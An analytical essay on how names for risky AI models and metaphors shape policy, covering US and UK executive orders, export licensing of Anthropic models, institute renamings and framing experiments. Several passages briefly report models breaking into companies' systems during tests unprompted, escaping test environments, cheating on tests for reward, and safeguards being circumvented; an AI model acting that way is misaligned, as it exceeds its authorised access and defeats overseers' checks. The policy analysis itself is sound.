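*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* used the order's definition in 2024 because there was no standard one. Many of the experts interviewed for it independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. Developers unsure what counted might report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, for fear that legal protections wouldn't cover their reports. Until the government set better criteria, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the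 models could do anything dangerous.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every action taken under the revoked order. The term lost its legal force because a new administration opposed the policy, not because anyone had shown that the definition failed.

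Its nearest successor is the "covered frontier model", a term from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control and other serious risks | Cyberattacks |
| Size and breadth | Tens of billions of weights, many uses | Not specified in the order |
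| Agency | Commerce Department received developers' reports | Director of the NSA decides which models qualify |
| Developer's duty | Report on training and safety tests | None; may give the government up to 30 days' early access |
| Test for inclusion | Published definition and computing threshold | Classified |

The new category omits biology and chemistry, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a virus but could not hack. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The firm also noted that the order places review within national security, where it will probably be a classified intelligence function and not a process with public rules. Officials finished the framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models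 remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

The order also states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Ten days after it appeared, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

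The important word here was "export", which in the 1990s already covered showing software to a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department has now extended it to cover using a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A model that falls outside every category with "dual-use" or "frontier" in its name can therefore still require a licence, because using it can count as an export.

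### From safety to security

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Its chair said security had been its focus from the start.

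In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within NIST and continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new duties included assessing foreign models, and that September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In both countries, priorities changed along with the names, but the testing most relevant to hacking and weapons continued. Despite its new name, AISI also kept working on subjects usually called safety. In July 2025, it launched a fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

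The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in American policy, from aligning AI with human values to protecting it against outside threats. Taken literally, the second aim would leave out much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, when models broke into real companies' systems during tests without any outsider directing them. The 2023 definition included evading human control as a danger, while the 2026 order's only criterion is a model's cyber abilities. The two dangers overlap because a model that can hack is also better able to escape, but testing a model's abilities does not show how it will act unprompted.

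In each case the government first decided to change its priorities and then chose a name to suit them, so the timing isn't evidence that the words "security" and "standards" changed the institutes' work. The words may have affected it later, by influencing who applied for jobs there or which ministers felt responsible for the budget, but public records contain little about that.

### Who has to prove what

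Small phrases can matter more than the names of categories. Clinton's 1996 order justified controls by saying that exporting encryption "could harm" national security. The panel in Bernstein's case cited a far stricter standard from the Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers case, under which the government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That standard requires the government to establish a near certainty, whereas "could harm" leaves the exporter to dispel a suspicion.

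AI developers have chosen a standard close to the first. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, although it had not confirmed that ability. OpenAI applied the same standard in its August 2026 warning about Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay might be the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

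The standard also determines whether a mathematical breakthrough should affect policy. In the earlier worked example, a strong result in mathematics raised the chance of danger from 7 per cent to between 22 and 57 per cent. The table shows when a regulator would act under three standards, using illustrative cut-offs.

| Standard | Nothing known (7%) | Strong in mathematics, low estimate (22%) | Strong in mathematics, high estimate (57%) |
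|---|---|---|---|
| Danger not ruled out (above 1%) | Act | Act | Act |
| Danger more likely than not (above 50%) | Wait | Wait | Act |
| Danger nearly certain (above 95%) | Wait | Wait | Wait |

A model's success at proving theorems can change a regulator's decision only if the standard of evidence for acting falls between the loosest and the strictest. Under the loosest standard, the regulator acts before the model has proved anything, and under the strictest, no theorem is enough to justify acting. People who argue about what a proof shows may actually disagree about which standard to use.

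### Whether metaphors change minds

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can affect opinion on policy comes from experiments by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky in 2011, with 1,482 participants in all. Participants read about rising crime in an invented city and proposed a response. In one experiment, 71 per cent of those who read that crime was a "beast" favoured stronger enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read that it was a "virus". The rest leaned towards social reform. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime statistics instead.

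Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated Thibodeau and Boroditsky's work on crime metaphors in four experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphors on people's policy preferences. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the effect reappeared when they updated the answer options.

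The two sets of findings are compatible if the true effect is small. An experiment needs about 125 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 71 and 54 per cent, and about 1,500 in each group for a difference between 60 and 55 per cent. A metaphor that changed the mind of one person in twenty could matter in a close vote, but experiments with a few hundred people would usually miss the effect.

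Stephen Flusberg and colleagues tested two metaphors closer to those used for AI. In 2017 they gave 3,000 Americans an article that described the response to climate change as a war, a race or an issue. Those who read about a "war" saw more urgency than those who read about a "race" and were more willing to change their own behaviour, but willingness to save energy does not necessarily mean support for a particular law.

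Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 people, in which they changed only the name of a decision-making system. Whether they called it "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or a "computer program" affected how complex people thought it was and, in some settings, how much they trusted it. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the common objection that alarming language distracts the public from present problems.

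In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans. The metaphors, which ranged from "tool" to "thief", helped predict who trusted AI and who was willing to use it. But the study can't show that calling AI a thief causes distrust, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to choose that word.

None of these experiments tested the terms people use for AI's success in mathematics, and none checked whether participants later voted differently or wrote to a legislator. Officials who decide on licences read much more than one article, so a single metaphor probably affects them less than it affects someone hearing about the subject for the first time.

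### Six ways to describe the same events

A term can still direct attention to one remedy and away from others.

| Term | Where it locates the danger | Remedy it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous mathematics" | In the theorem | Review before publication | What the model can do besides proofs |
| "A general model with hacking skill" | In one ability of the model | Hacking tests, tiered access, help for defenders | Other dangerous abilities |
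| "Weapon" | In the thing itself, whoever has it | Licences, export bans, military custody | Defensive and everyday uses |
| "Arms race" | In a rival's progress | Either moving faster or a treaty | Criminals, and accidents at home |
| "Warning shot" | In a worse event still to come | An investigation and a pause | How likely the worse event is |
| "Mathocalypse" | In the upheaval of a profession | Rules on credit, checking and training | Security |

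The phrase "dangerous mathematics" accurately describes a few results, such as the attacks on widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret in December 2026. It poorly describes the unit-distance proof and nearly all of the 722 manuscripts. A government that took the phrase literally would create a board to review theorems. The board would inconvenience thousands of mathematicians and would not address a model that can hack but has produced no published mathematics.

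"A general model with hacking skill" is clumsy, but it is the only one of the six terms that tests can confirm or refute. It also ties restrictions to a measured ability, so they can end if the tests turn out to have been wrong. "Weapon" provides no such grounds for ending them, because people rarely expect a weapon to stop being one. It also suggests that the military should own the model and that defenders such as hospitals should not have it.

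People who talk of an "arms race" can draw opposite conclusions about policy. Those who think the winner will be safe want to speed up, while those who think both sides will lose want a treaty. The June order is closer to the first view, since it lists "global AI dominance" among its aims.

OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot". People usually fire warning shots on purpose, and somebody else receives the warning. OpenAI ran the test that led to the break-in, but the phrase makes the company sound like a recipient of the warning, so its responsibility is easier to overlook. Still, "warning shot" encourages people to learn from an incident before a worse one happens, which "accident" might not.

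The October release of hundreds of proofs got the most colourful names. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) lists "drop", "dump", "carpet bombing" and "mathocalypse". The article is about unreadable papers, retractions and whether anyone can trust the results, but the last two names sound like a security threat. A legislator who saw only the headlines might therefore propose security rules when people were asking for better references.

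### What the Fields medallists meant by "misalignment"

The same confusion could arise from a more sober word. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, issued a statement on 11 September 2026. Tao (2026) published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao.

In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The medallists use the word mainly for a conflict between groups of people. They write that AI companies want to solve famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians want to understand why results are true. They fear that a rapid supply of answers will leave no time to extract the ideas, credit earlier work or train students on suitable problems. They do not mention weapons or hacking.

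The two meanings overlap. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that pursuing the proxy can damage the goal. A model that learns to cheat on a test because training rewards high scores fails in the same way. The medallists chose the word with care, since they also describe the dispute as part of "broader alignment issues" affecting other professions and society.

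But the two dangers need different remedies. Testing whether a model deceives its developers would not help a student whose thesis problem a company has just solved, and a fair system of credit would not stop a model from escaping its test environment. Anyone who cites the statement as a warning from 25 leading mathematicians about dangerous AI should add that the danger they describe is to intellectual work. The statement is not evidence for or against a security threat.

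### Alarm and neglect

People who prefer mild language fear that alarm leads to secrecy and overreach. Their best evidence comes from the encryption export controls. The appeals panel found that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves, and it cited a 1996 report in which software vendors said they had reason to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction with the rules. A secret standard can have the same effect on AI developers, who cannot easily challenge a rule they are not free to discuss.

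Warnings of danger can also be good publicity, as sceptics said of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview. Proving theorems can be good publicity too. Information Age observes that people see mathematics as very hard, so success in it supports the idea that OpenAI is approaching human-level general intelligence, which could help the company's planned stock market launch.

People who prefer strong language, by contrast, fear that a mild description will cause people to neglect a real danger. Commercial pressure can also favour mild language. Axios reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to cut back on "doomer talk", though another investor found the company's warnings credible. Anthropic had also softened its commitment to pause development in response to dangerous abilities. The word "voluntary" in the June order has a more direct effect because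 it means a developer can decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in coverage.

Whether alarming or bland wording is the greater worry depends on what it describes. Alarm about mathematics itself is likely to do more harm than good, because most theorems are harmless and benefit from open checking. But when a model has broken into a hardened system in tests, a bland phrase such as "advanced capabilities" could leave a hospital's managers unaware that they need to install security patches faster.

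It is much harder to show that anyone's choice of words has changed a rule. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic because a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. The government might have responded to that information the same way even if the public debate had been less alarmed.

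The encryption case comes closest to a natural experiment, because the government changed the label in 1996 while the software stayed the same. Exporters still needed licences, judges still found the system unconstitutional, and the large exception came only after the government lost in court several times. The new label may have helped by moving the decisions to a department that also promotes trade. But companies would have wanted to sell encryption abroad, and customers would have wanted to buy it, whatever the government called it.
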